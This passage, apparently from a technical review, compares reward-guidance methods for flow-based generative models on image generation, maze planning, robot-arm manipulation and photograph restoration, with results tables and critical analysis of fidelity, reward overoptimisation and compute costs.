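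| Reward | Score, unguided | Score, flow guidance | GenEval, flow guidance | Score, GLASS guidance | GenEval, GLASS guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 34.9 | 37.3 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 23.4 | 24.3 | 63.4 | 23.9 | 63.6 |
| HPSv2 | 0.302 | 0.320 | 63.0 | 0.314 | 63.9 |
| ImageReward | 0.884 | 1.387 | 62.7 | 1.315 | 64.7 |

The unguided model scored 63.8 on GenEval. Ordinary flow guidance, which uses the ODE, raised every reward but lowered GenEval each time. With ImageReward, for example, the reward rose from 0.884 to 1.387 while GenEval fell to 62.7. GenEval fell even when the reward was CLIP, which also measures how well images match their prompts, though less literally.

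GLASS guidance raised each reward by less. Its GenEval score rose by 0.9 points with ImageReward and 0.1 with HPSv2, but fell slightly with CLIP and PickScore. Holderrieth and colleagues write in their summary that GLASS guidance improves GenEval, which is therefore true for only two of the four rewards.

These changes are small. GenEval has 553 prompts, and with the usual four images per prompt, chance could move the score by nearly a point. The fall under flow guidance is more convincing because it occurs with all four rewards, but the four experiments share a model and a set of prompts, so they aren't fully independent.

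With ordinary SDE sampling, guidance instead raised the GenEval score, from 57.0 to between 60.1 and 61.3, depending on the reward. The SDE makes blurry images when it takes only 50 steps, so the reward may have corrected some of the sampler's errors. A poor baseline can therefore make guidance look helpful. Unguided ODE sampling still did better than any of the guided SDE runs.

It's hard to tell from a single guidance strength whether GLASS steers better or just less, so Holderrieth and colleagues varied the strength, using ImageReward as the reward. At the same ImageReward, GLASS had the highest GenEval score of the three samplers. Every method could keep raising ImageReward, but strong guidance caused visible artefacts. They warn that their metrics don't properly capture these artefacts, so a curve of ImageReward against GenEval can look good even where the images are deteriorating.

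### Prompts far from the image class

Rewards can fail much more clearly when the prompt describes something the model is unlikely to produce. *When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests this with a flow map that generates images of a chosen ImageNet class. The paper uses 50 pairs, each combining a chosen class, such as pandas, with a steering prompt for a different one, such as a lion. It uses CLIP to measure how far apart the two descriptions in each pair are.

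For similar classes, steering could change the animal successfully. When they steered from panda to lion, a classifier that played no part in the steering gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. Past a certain distance between the descriptions, the results changed:

- HPSv2, the steering reward, stayed at 0.34, close to its value when the class and the prompt matched.
- Two separate classifiers gave the prompted class a probability of only about 0.14.
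- ImageReward fell to −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matching pairs.
- In DINOv2's feature space, the images were far from both the original class and the prompted one.

The same pattern appeared with PickScore as the steering reward. The distant prompts appeared to work almost as well as the matching ones when judged only by the steering score.

The tilted distribution helps explain why such prompts are difficult. Suppose only one in a million of the model's panda images looks like a lion. To make lions as common as pandas, a lion's reward would have to exceed a panda's by log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. HPSv2 scores usually differ by only a few hundredths. If lions score 0.05 higher, the sampler has to multiply HPSv2 by about 276, which also multiplies every error in the score. With a smaller multiplier, exact steering would mostly return pandas that score well on the lion prompt.

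The paper also tests a second reward, π, which uses a classifier to assess whether an image is a valid member of its class, making the total reward r + λπ. Raising λ preserved the class better but lowered the steering reward, along a smooth curve that the paper describes as a trade-off rather than a fix.

They also warn that all four checks share CLIP-style pretraining, so they treat the checks as proxies for the truth. Shared errors would normally make the checks too lenient towards the steering reward, so their strong disagreement with HPSv2 is more telling. The exact probabilities are less certain, and the study covers only one generative model.

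### Real trade-offs and avoidable losses

A loss of fidelity is a real trade-off if it would remain even with an exact sampler and a scorer that measured exactly what the user wants. Neither exists for images, but comparing methods can show that some losses were avoidable. If two methods follow the text equally well but one preserves the person's identity better, the other method's additional loss of identity wasn't needed to follow the text.

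By this test, plain guidance lost identity unnecessarily in the face edits. The change in the picture as a whole looks more like a necessary result of following the text. BLIP-ITM (text alignment) and LPIPS (perceptual distance from the original image) both increase from FlowGrad to plain guidance to conflict-aware guidance, as one would expect, because an edit such as giving someone curly hair has to change the image.

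The fall in GenEval on FLUX was also avoidable. At the same reduced image size, Holderrieth and colleagues steered by selecting among eight particles, with ImageReward as the reward. ImageReward reached 1.45, slightly higher than with flow guidance, and GenEval rose to 72.7, whereas flow guidance had lowered it to 62.7. Adding gradients to the selection raised the two scores to 1.52 and 73.1. Selection therefore avoided the trade-off between ImageReward and prompt following, but it required more computation, using eight times as many network evaluations.

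In the ImageNet experiment, the class and a distant prompt genuinely conflict, because no image is typical of both. But many of the failed images had high HPSv2 scores while resembling neither class, so the user may lose nothing by accepting a lower score to keep the class. Exact steering with a moderate reward would avoid images so unlike the model's own, which suggests that both the approximate sampler and the scorer contributed to these failures.

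Conflicts between preference scorers are different again. If PickScore and ImageReward disagree about an image, the user doesn't necessarily have two goals, because both scores are estimates of what people like. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, treat such scorers as clues to one hidden reward r*. For an exact sampler with a small strength λ, the divergence between the distribution the user wants and the one that a substitute reward r produces is about

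KL ≈ (λ²/2)·Var(r* − r)

where the variance is over the model's unsteered samples. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage from a faulty scorer, even if the sampler makes no errors. A better combination of scorers reduces the variance, but only down to a limit, because no combination can recover information that all of them lack.

They tested this on ImageNet images with four reward models, HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP. A fifth, Skywork-VL-Reward 7B, served as the hidden reward. For each pair of class and prompt, they fitted a weighted sum of the four models' scores to only 32 Skywork scores, then steered with flow map reward guidance. The table shows averages over seven pairs. The first measure is the distance in feature space from the images that ideal steering by Skywork would produce, and the second is the gap in average Skywork score. Lower is better for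 both.

| Steering reward | Distance from ideal images | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 7.51 |
| Scorers treated as separate goals (ParetoFlow) | 0.089 | 5.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.060 | 2.73 |
| Fixed weights from ReNO | 0.050 | 2.10 |
| Best single scorer | 0.050 | 2.57 |
| Fitted weights | 0.032 | 1.27 |

ParetoFlow brought the average score closer to the ideal but left the images farther from the ideal than they were without steering. Fitting the weights reduced both errors without changing the image model, so the choice of scorer caused part of the loss under the other rewards. When Sargood and colleagues fitted the weights to 128 rankings instead of 32 scores, the distance was 0.037, still better than the 0.042 for the best single scorer.

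The comparison somewhat favours every steering method, because Sargood and colleagues chose each method's strength using the distance between its images and the ideal ones. Computing that distance requires many scores from the hidden reward, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. When they steered a language model, stronger guidance could bring the distribution of scores closer to the ideal but leave the texts themselves farther from the ideal than unsteered text. Matching the ideal average score from an independent judge therefore doesn't guarantee the right samples.

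## Approximate and exact guidance compared on the same tasks

A learned image scorer can share errors with the reward that steered the sampler, so a good score doesn't prove that an image is good. Other tasks allow more direct checks, such as calculating a sample's distance from data that follow a known formula, or testing whether a planned path crosses a wall or a simulated robot stacks a cube. Yu and colleagues used tasks like these to test steering with several rewards, and Feng and colleagues did the same for single rewards.

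### Three clusters with known positions

The simplest test uses points in a plane, drawn from three equally common Gaussian clusters centred at (8, 8), (8, −8) and (0, 10), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The task is to steer samples towards the cluster that two trained classifiers label [1, 0]. This pair of labels causes the worst conflict between the classifiers' gradients.

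Exact samples would have a coverage (the share within two standard deviations of the right cluster's centre) of 86.5%, so a method can miss in either direction. Yu and colleagues report:

| Method | Coverage | Gap from exact | Probability of the right labels | Time per sample (ms) | Training trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient guidance (cov-G) | 71.7% | −14.8 | 89.6% | 0.38 | None |
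| PCGrad | 75.2% | −11.3 | 92.5% | 0.42 | None |
| Guidance matching | 84.5% | −2.0 | 100.0% | 2.81 | 10.24 million |
| GLASS-FKS, 4 particles | 78.6% | −7.9 | 90.3% | 297 | None |
| GLASS-FKS, 16 particles | 90.8% | +4.3 | 99.7% | 296 | None |
| Conflict-aware guidance, short training | 83.7% | −2.8 | 99.3% | 0.72 | 180,000 |
| Conflict-aware guidance, longer training | 93.8% | +7.3 | 100.0% | 4.20 | 1.57 million |

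Guidance matching has the smallest gap from exact sampling, and conflict-aware guidance has a smaller gap with the shorter training than with the longer. The gap is only one measure, however, and a sampler with some stray points and some bunching could reach 86.5% by chance.

Unlike plain guidance, GLASS-FKS with four particles probably has low coverage because some runs end in the wrong cluster, not because the particles leave the data. If 90.3% of its samples land in the right cluster and are spread correctly there, coverage should be 0.903 × 86.5% = 78.1%, almost exactly the reported figure. Runs can easily end in the wrong cluster because only a third of the model's samples belong to the right one. Four independent draws would all miss it 20% of the time, and sixteen would do so 0.2% of the time.

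The times include training, spread over the generated samples. Guidance matching used 6.5 times as many training trajectories as the longer version of conflict-aware guidance but took less time, because it can collect its data in advance and in parallel. Conflict-aware guidance has to generate its data with the guided sampler. The paper claims a roughly 20-fold reduction in data, but this average includes label pairs that need little or no correction.

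GLASS-FKS took the same time with 4 particles as with 16, so the particles must have run in parallel, and the running time doesn't reflect the fourfold difference in computation. It took about 780 times as long as plain guidance here but only 3.6 times as long in the maze test below. The larger ratio is probably due more to how the code grouped samples into batches than to the algorithms themselves.

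Guidance matching doesn't appear in the later tests because, according to Yu and colleagues, it requires samples that already satisfy every constraint. That overstates the requirement, since the original method trains on ordinary data weighted by exp(r), and Feng and colleagues used it for robot planning. The method would struggle if good samples were very rare in the data, but a test could have shown how much.

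### Planning a path through a maze

In Maze2D, a flow model plans the route of a small robot. A plan has 48 steps, each with a position, a velocity and a force, for a total of 288 numbers. The model takes the maze, the start and the destination as inputs, and was trained on collision-free routes made by BIT*, a classical path-planning algorithm. The rewards add extra obstacles and goals that were not part of training. Each extra obstacle lowers the reward by exp(−d²/4) at distance d from its centre, and each extra goal raises it by the same amount.

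The four combinations are two fixed obstacles, two extra goals, two moving obstacles, and one fixed and one moving obstacle. The moving obstacles stop after the first 3 of the 48 steps, so this is a mild test of avoiding moving agents.

Each cell below gives three results. Safety is the percentage of paths that avoid the maze walls, as the original model learned to do. Violations are the average number of new obstacles hit or extra goals missed per path. Success is the percentage of paths that reach their destination.

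| Method | Fixed obstacles | Extra goals | Moving obstacles | One of each obstacle | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 39 / 0.3 / 16 | 41 / 1.7 / 23 | 39 / 0.9 / 42 | 34 / 1.1 / 12 | 150 |
| PCGrad | 44 / 0.2 / 27 | 47 / 1.5 / 32 | 41 / 0.7 / 46 | 35 / 0.9 / 18 | 175 |
| Conflict-aware guidance | 74 / 0.0 / 79 | 63 / 0.8 / 72 | 49 / 0.2 / 61 | 43 / 0.3 / 36 | 168 |
| GLASS-FKS | 78 / 0.3 / 100 | 56 / 0.6 / 100 | 71 / 0.4 / 100 | 68 / 0.5 / 100 | 533 |
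| MPPI | 100 / 0.0 / 41 | 62 / 1.5 / 69 | 58 / 0.5 / 63 | 47 / 0.4 / 69 | 242 |
| MPPI with conflict-aware guidance | 100 / 0.0 / 98 | 100 / 0.0 / 96 | 96 / 0.1 / 94 | 95 / 0.2 / 92 | 266 |

GLASS-FKS reached 100% success in all four settings and was safer than conflict-aware guidance in three of them, but it took about 3.2 times as long per plan. These results contradict the paper's general claim that conflict-aware guidance consistently beats the best existing methods.

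A path can count as successful even if it goes through a wall. With extra goals, GLASS-FKS had 100% success but only 56% safety, so 44% of its paths hit a wall. It also missed an average of 0.6 extra goals per path, so success apparently means only reaching the planner's original destination.

A more useful figure is the share of paths that are both safe and successful. For GLASS-FKS this equals the safety rate, because every path succeeds. For conflict-aware guidance it can't exceed the lower of the safety and success rates. In the setting with one obstacle of each kind, the share is 68% for GLASS-FKS and at most 36% for conflict-aware guidance. GLASS-FKS is also ahead with fixed obstacles (78% against at most 74%) and with moving ones (71% against at most 49%). With extra goals, the published numbers aren't enough to tell which is better.

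In every setting, however, the safer of the two methods also had more violations. With obstacles, GLASS-FKS kept closer to what the original planner had learned, while conflict-aware guidance was better at avoiding the new obstacles. With extra goals, the reverse was true. The comparison is therefore partly a trade-off between fidelity and reward, and results from a single configuration of each method can't show whether one would still do better at an equal level of violations.

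Plain guidance produced paths that jumped across obstacles or had sharp kinks, and when given two extra goals, it missed an average of 1.7 of them. The test's design may explain some of this. Planners of this kind often overwrite the start and destination with their correct values at every step, but Yu and colleagues left that out to see how well each method preserves what the model learned. A planner on a working robot would probably include this step, which should raise the success rates. The comparison also lacks an unguided baseline, so the share of wall collisions that guidance causes is unknown.

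Combining conflict-aware guidance with model predictive path integral control (MPPI) gave the best results. MPPI, a classical planning method, makes many random variations of a plan, weights them by reward and averages them, here over 30 rounds. On its own, MPPI never hit a wall or a fixed obstacle, but it reached the destination only 41% of the time in that setting. With conflict-aware guidance added, at least 98%, 96%, 90% and 87% of paths in the four settings were both safe and successful. Excluding training, each plan took half as long to produce as with GLASS-FKS. Nobody tested MPPI with GLASS-FKS, so some of the improvement might come from giving MPPI a better starting plan, whichever method produced it.

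In Yu and colleagues' experiments, conflict-aware guidance succeeded 79% of the time with two obstacles but only 34% with six fixed obstacles. Plain guidance dropped less, from 16% to 12%, because its success rate was already low with two obstacles, although they describe it as collapsing with six.

### Picking up and stacking cubes

The order reversed on the simulated robot-arm tasks in ManiSkill2, where the input is a cloud of 4,096 coloured points showing the arm's surroundings. The flow model learned each task from 100 expert demonstrations. It generates a short sequence of actions at a time, each with seven numbers for movement, rotation and the gripper. Without added constraints, it succeeded in all 100 test episodes, so any failure under guidance is due to the constraints or the steering.

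The added rewards penalise hitting two fixed obstacles, and in one stacking test they also penalise jerky movement. One of the picking tests adds a goal position instead. Each cell gives violations and the success rate:

| Method | Stacking, obstacles | Stacking, obstacles and smoothness | Picking, obstacles | Picking, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 1.2 / 12% | 1.8 / 9% | 0.4 / 58% | 0.8 / 46% |
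| PCGrad | 1.5 / 0% | 2.2 / 0% | 0.8 / 10% | 1.3 / 7% |
| GLASS-FKS | 0.6 / 32% | 1.1 / 24% | 0.2 / 90% | 0.5 / 82% |
| Conflict-aware guidance | 0.1 / 72% | 0.4 / 61% | 0.0 / 100% | 0.1 / 94% |

Conflict-aware guidance had the fewest violations and the highest success rate in all four tests. In stacking, the gap between the two methods is far larger than their variation between runs, which was about 8 to 13 points.

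Yu and colleagues attribute GLASS-FKS's poor stacking results to its high sampling variance, since stacking requires placing one cube precisely on another. They add that the method works well when the requested outcome is common in the training data, which would explain why it did better at picking.

Variance from the random steps shouldn't cause the failures by itself, because GLASS Flows preserve the model's distribution when the network is perfect and the steps are small, and this model's own samples stacked the cube every time. The failures might come from too few inner steps, or from selection favouring a detour around an obstacle that puts the arm in a position missing from the 100 demonstrations. Running GLASS Flows without a reward would help separate these causes, but the paper doesn't include this test.

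The settings may also have affected the results. GLASS-FKS used eight particles and a noise correlation of ρ = 0.95, whereas Holderrieth and colleagues got their best results on FLUX with ρ = 0.4. The standard deviation of the fresh noise is √(1 − ρ²) times the noise level at the new time, or 31% of that level for ρ = 0.95 and 92% for ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.95, copies of a particle stay similar, which leaves less variety to select from. A lower ρ might have helped, or it might have made precise placement even harder.

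In all four tests, PCGrad did worse than simply adding the gradients. Yu and colleagues conclude that gradient surgery can't handle precise tasks with several constraints, but this mostly restates the result. One plausible cause is that the guidance was too strong. PCGrad can make the sum of opposed gradients longer, and the plain sum was already doing damage in these tests.

Plain guidance should be tested at several strengths. The arm succeeds every time at zero strength and 9% to 58% of the time at the published setting. A weaker setting might avoid most obstacles and still complete the task. Without results at intermediate strengths, or the number of violations by the unguided policy, it's hard to say how much of the improvement needed a learned correction.

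### Restoring photographs

Methods for steering by a single reward can be compared on damaged photographs, because the restored images can be checked against the originals. Feng and colleagues used 3,000 portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. They removed a box of 40 by 40 pixels from the centre, shrank the image fourfold, or blurred it, and added noise in every case. The reward measures how closely a restored image would match the damaged one if it were damaged in the same way.

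Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the restored pixels directly with the original, without a learned network, and higher is better. For a model trained with independent noise, the results (FID, where lower is better, then PSNR) were:

| Guidance | Missing box | Fourfold enlargement | Deblurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set scalar (cov-A) | 7.7 / 26.0 | 31.8 / 22.8 | 16.1 / 24.2 |
| ΠGDM variant with no backward pass | 11.5 / 28.0 | 33.0 / 23.8 | 13.4 / 24.3 |
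| Plain gradient guidance (cov-G) | 19.7 / 27.0 | 13.9 / 27.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 |
| ΠGDM | 15.3 / 25.5 | 10.5 / 27.0 | 12.6 / 28.3 |
| Monte Carlo guidance | 26.4 / 9.1 | 26.8 / 10.1 | 26.8 / 10.0 |

ΠGDM, which corrects for uncertainty about the endpoint, performed best overall. With two further measures of similarity to the original included, it came first in 8 of 12 comparisons. It also came first in 8 of 12 with a second model, which was trained on optimal-transport pairs from small batches.

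The approximate methods worked well for filling in the missing box but poorly for enlargement, probably because the measurement fixes much more of the image in the first task. The box covers 2.4% of the image, so the reward gradient gives the right correction for nearly every pixel. A fourfold reduction in each dimension leaves one measured value for every sixteen pixels, and the sampler has to infer the rest from how pixels vary together. That information is in the endpoint covariance, which the approximate methods leave out.

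Monte Carlo guidance failed at all three tasks. A PSNR of 10 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 32% of the full brightness range, compared with 4.5% at a PSNR of 27. Feng and colleagues explain that a random set of faces contains almost none that resemble the damaged photograph.

Its FID was still better than that of the two low-compute methods for enlargement. The restored faces were more realistic as a group but looked little like the photographs. A method can therefore fail on realism or on agreement with the reward without failing on both, so ranking the methods by either measure alone would have been misleading.

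### Planning with a learned critic

The same Monte Carlo method also performed best in robot planning. Feng and colleagues used nine datasets of recorded behaviour from D4RL, a collection for learning control without new trials. The data show three simulated bodies (a two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, a one-legged hopper and a walker) moving with varying skill. A flow model generates 20-step plans, and a separate network, the critic, predicts future reward and steers the model towards better plans. The simulator then scores how well the body moves, with 100 matching an expert.

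| Guidance | Average score, independent noise | Average score, small-batch optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Hand-set scalar (cov-A) | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Plain gradient guidance (cov-G) | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Endpoints drawn from a fitted Gaussian | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Monte Carlo guidance | 79.4 | 81.0 |
| Guidance matching, best of four losses | 72.2 | 67.4 |

Monte Carlo guidance beat plain gradient guidance by about 3.5 points with each model. About half of that lead came from one dataset, HalfCheetah with a mix of medium and expert behaviour, and some scores varied by more than 15 points between runs. The advantage is probably real but modest. Guidance matching did worse, even with its best training loss.

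The critic supplies the reward and the simulator supplies the score, so this test can reveal reward hacking. Feng and colleagues reweighted the critic's predictions for unguided plans to work out how its predictions should be distributed under exact tilting. Monte Carlo guidance matched that distribution closely. The gradient methods produced plans with higher predicted rewards, but those plans did worse on average in the simulator. This is probably because the gradients led to plans unlike any in the critic's training data, and the critic overestimated their rewards.

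Exact guidance therefore helped when good plans were common enough to appear in a small set of samples, at most 128 plans here.

### Counting the cost

A time per sample can obscure most of the computation involved. Based on Jeon and Kim's timings on FLUX.2-klein-4B, 50 steps of plain gradient guidance take about as long as 150 ordinary model calls, plus the time to compute the reward, because guidance requires backward passes.

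PCGrad and conflict-aware guidance compute a separate gradient for each reward, whereas plain guidance can compute a single gradient of the total reward. With two rewards, conflict-aware guidance added only 12% to the planning time in Maze2D. The extra computation should grow with the number of rewards and the size of the model.

Particle methods avoid backward passes but repeat the whole sampling run for every particle. Holderrieth and colleagues therefore needed 400 model calls per final image on FLUX.

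Best-of-8 also takes 400 calls and was a strong competitor in those image tests. Yu and colleagues don't include it in their planning and robot baselines, and Feng and colleagues deliberately excluded methods that generate several plans and select one. Drawing a few unguided plans and keeping the best might therefore achieve some of the gains from better guidance.

Monte Carlo guidance takes little compute once its samples have been drawn, because it can reuse their scores at every step. Learned guidance has to be retrained for new rewards. For conflict-aware guidance, this took 10.2 minutes for Maze2D and 20.4 minutes for the robot arm.

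For Maze2D, the saving over GLASS-FKS is 532.7 − 168.4 = 364.3 milliseconds per plan. If the printed times exclude training, the 612 seconds of training pay off after

612 / 0.3643 ≈ 1,700 plans

The paper is unclear about whether its reported times include training. The text defines time as training and inference together, but the table labels it inference time and lists training time separately. The reported times more likely exclude training, because spreading it over the 100 test plans would add 6.1 seconds to each, and the difference from plain guidance is only 18 milliseconds. Training would have to be spread over more than 33,000 plans to fit within that difference.

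The same calculation gives about 2,300 plans for the combination with MPPI and about 4,200 action sequences for cube stacking. For stacking, though, the higher success rate is a better reason to do the training than the time saved.

These figures assume that one trained network is used for all the samples. As described, the network receives only the noisy sample and the time, not the obstacles' positions. If so, moving an obstacle would require retraining, and a robot in a new room would wait ten minutes for its first plan, compared with half a second for GLASS-FKS. Yu and colleagues place obstacles at random but don't say whether they retrained the network for each arrangement.

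The table below compares the method families on the tasks in this section.

| Method family | Fidelity | Reward satisfaction | Cost | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient with a hand-set scalar (cov-A) | Good for a small missing box, poor for enlargement | Moderate | One model call per step | Differentiable reward and a tuned schedule |
| Gradient through the model (cov-G, DPS) | Acceptable with one reward, poor under conflict | Can raise the predicted reward more than the real outcome | One model call and one backward pass per step | Differentiable reward and enough memory |
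| ΠGDM | Best overall for restoring photographs | High | Similar to cov-G | A known linear measurement |
| PCGrad | Slightly better than adding gradients in clusters and mazes, much worse on the robot arm | Low on the robot arm | One gradient per reward at each step | Differentiable rewards |
| Conflict-aware guidance | Few stray samples, but too little variety and many wall collisions | High on the robot arm, mixed in mazes | Slightly above cov-G, plus 10 to 20 minutes of training | Differentiable rewards and training for each combination |
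| Monte Carlo guidance | Close to the target in planning | High in planning, very low for photographs | Low once the samples exist | Samples that already score well |
| Guidance matching | Close to the correct coverage in clusters | High in clusters, moderate in planning | One small network per step, plus training | Data and a training run for each reward |
| Particle selection (GLASS-FKS) | Best of the stand-alone guidance methods in three of four maze settings, poor at stacking | Improves with more particles | An ordinary sampling run for every particle | Random transitions, but no reward gradient |
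| MPPI with conflict-aware guidance | Best in mazes | Best in mazes | About half the time of GLASS-FKS per plan, plus training | A planning task and a trained correction |
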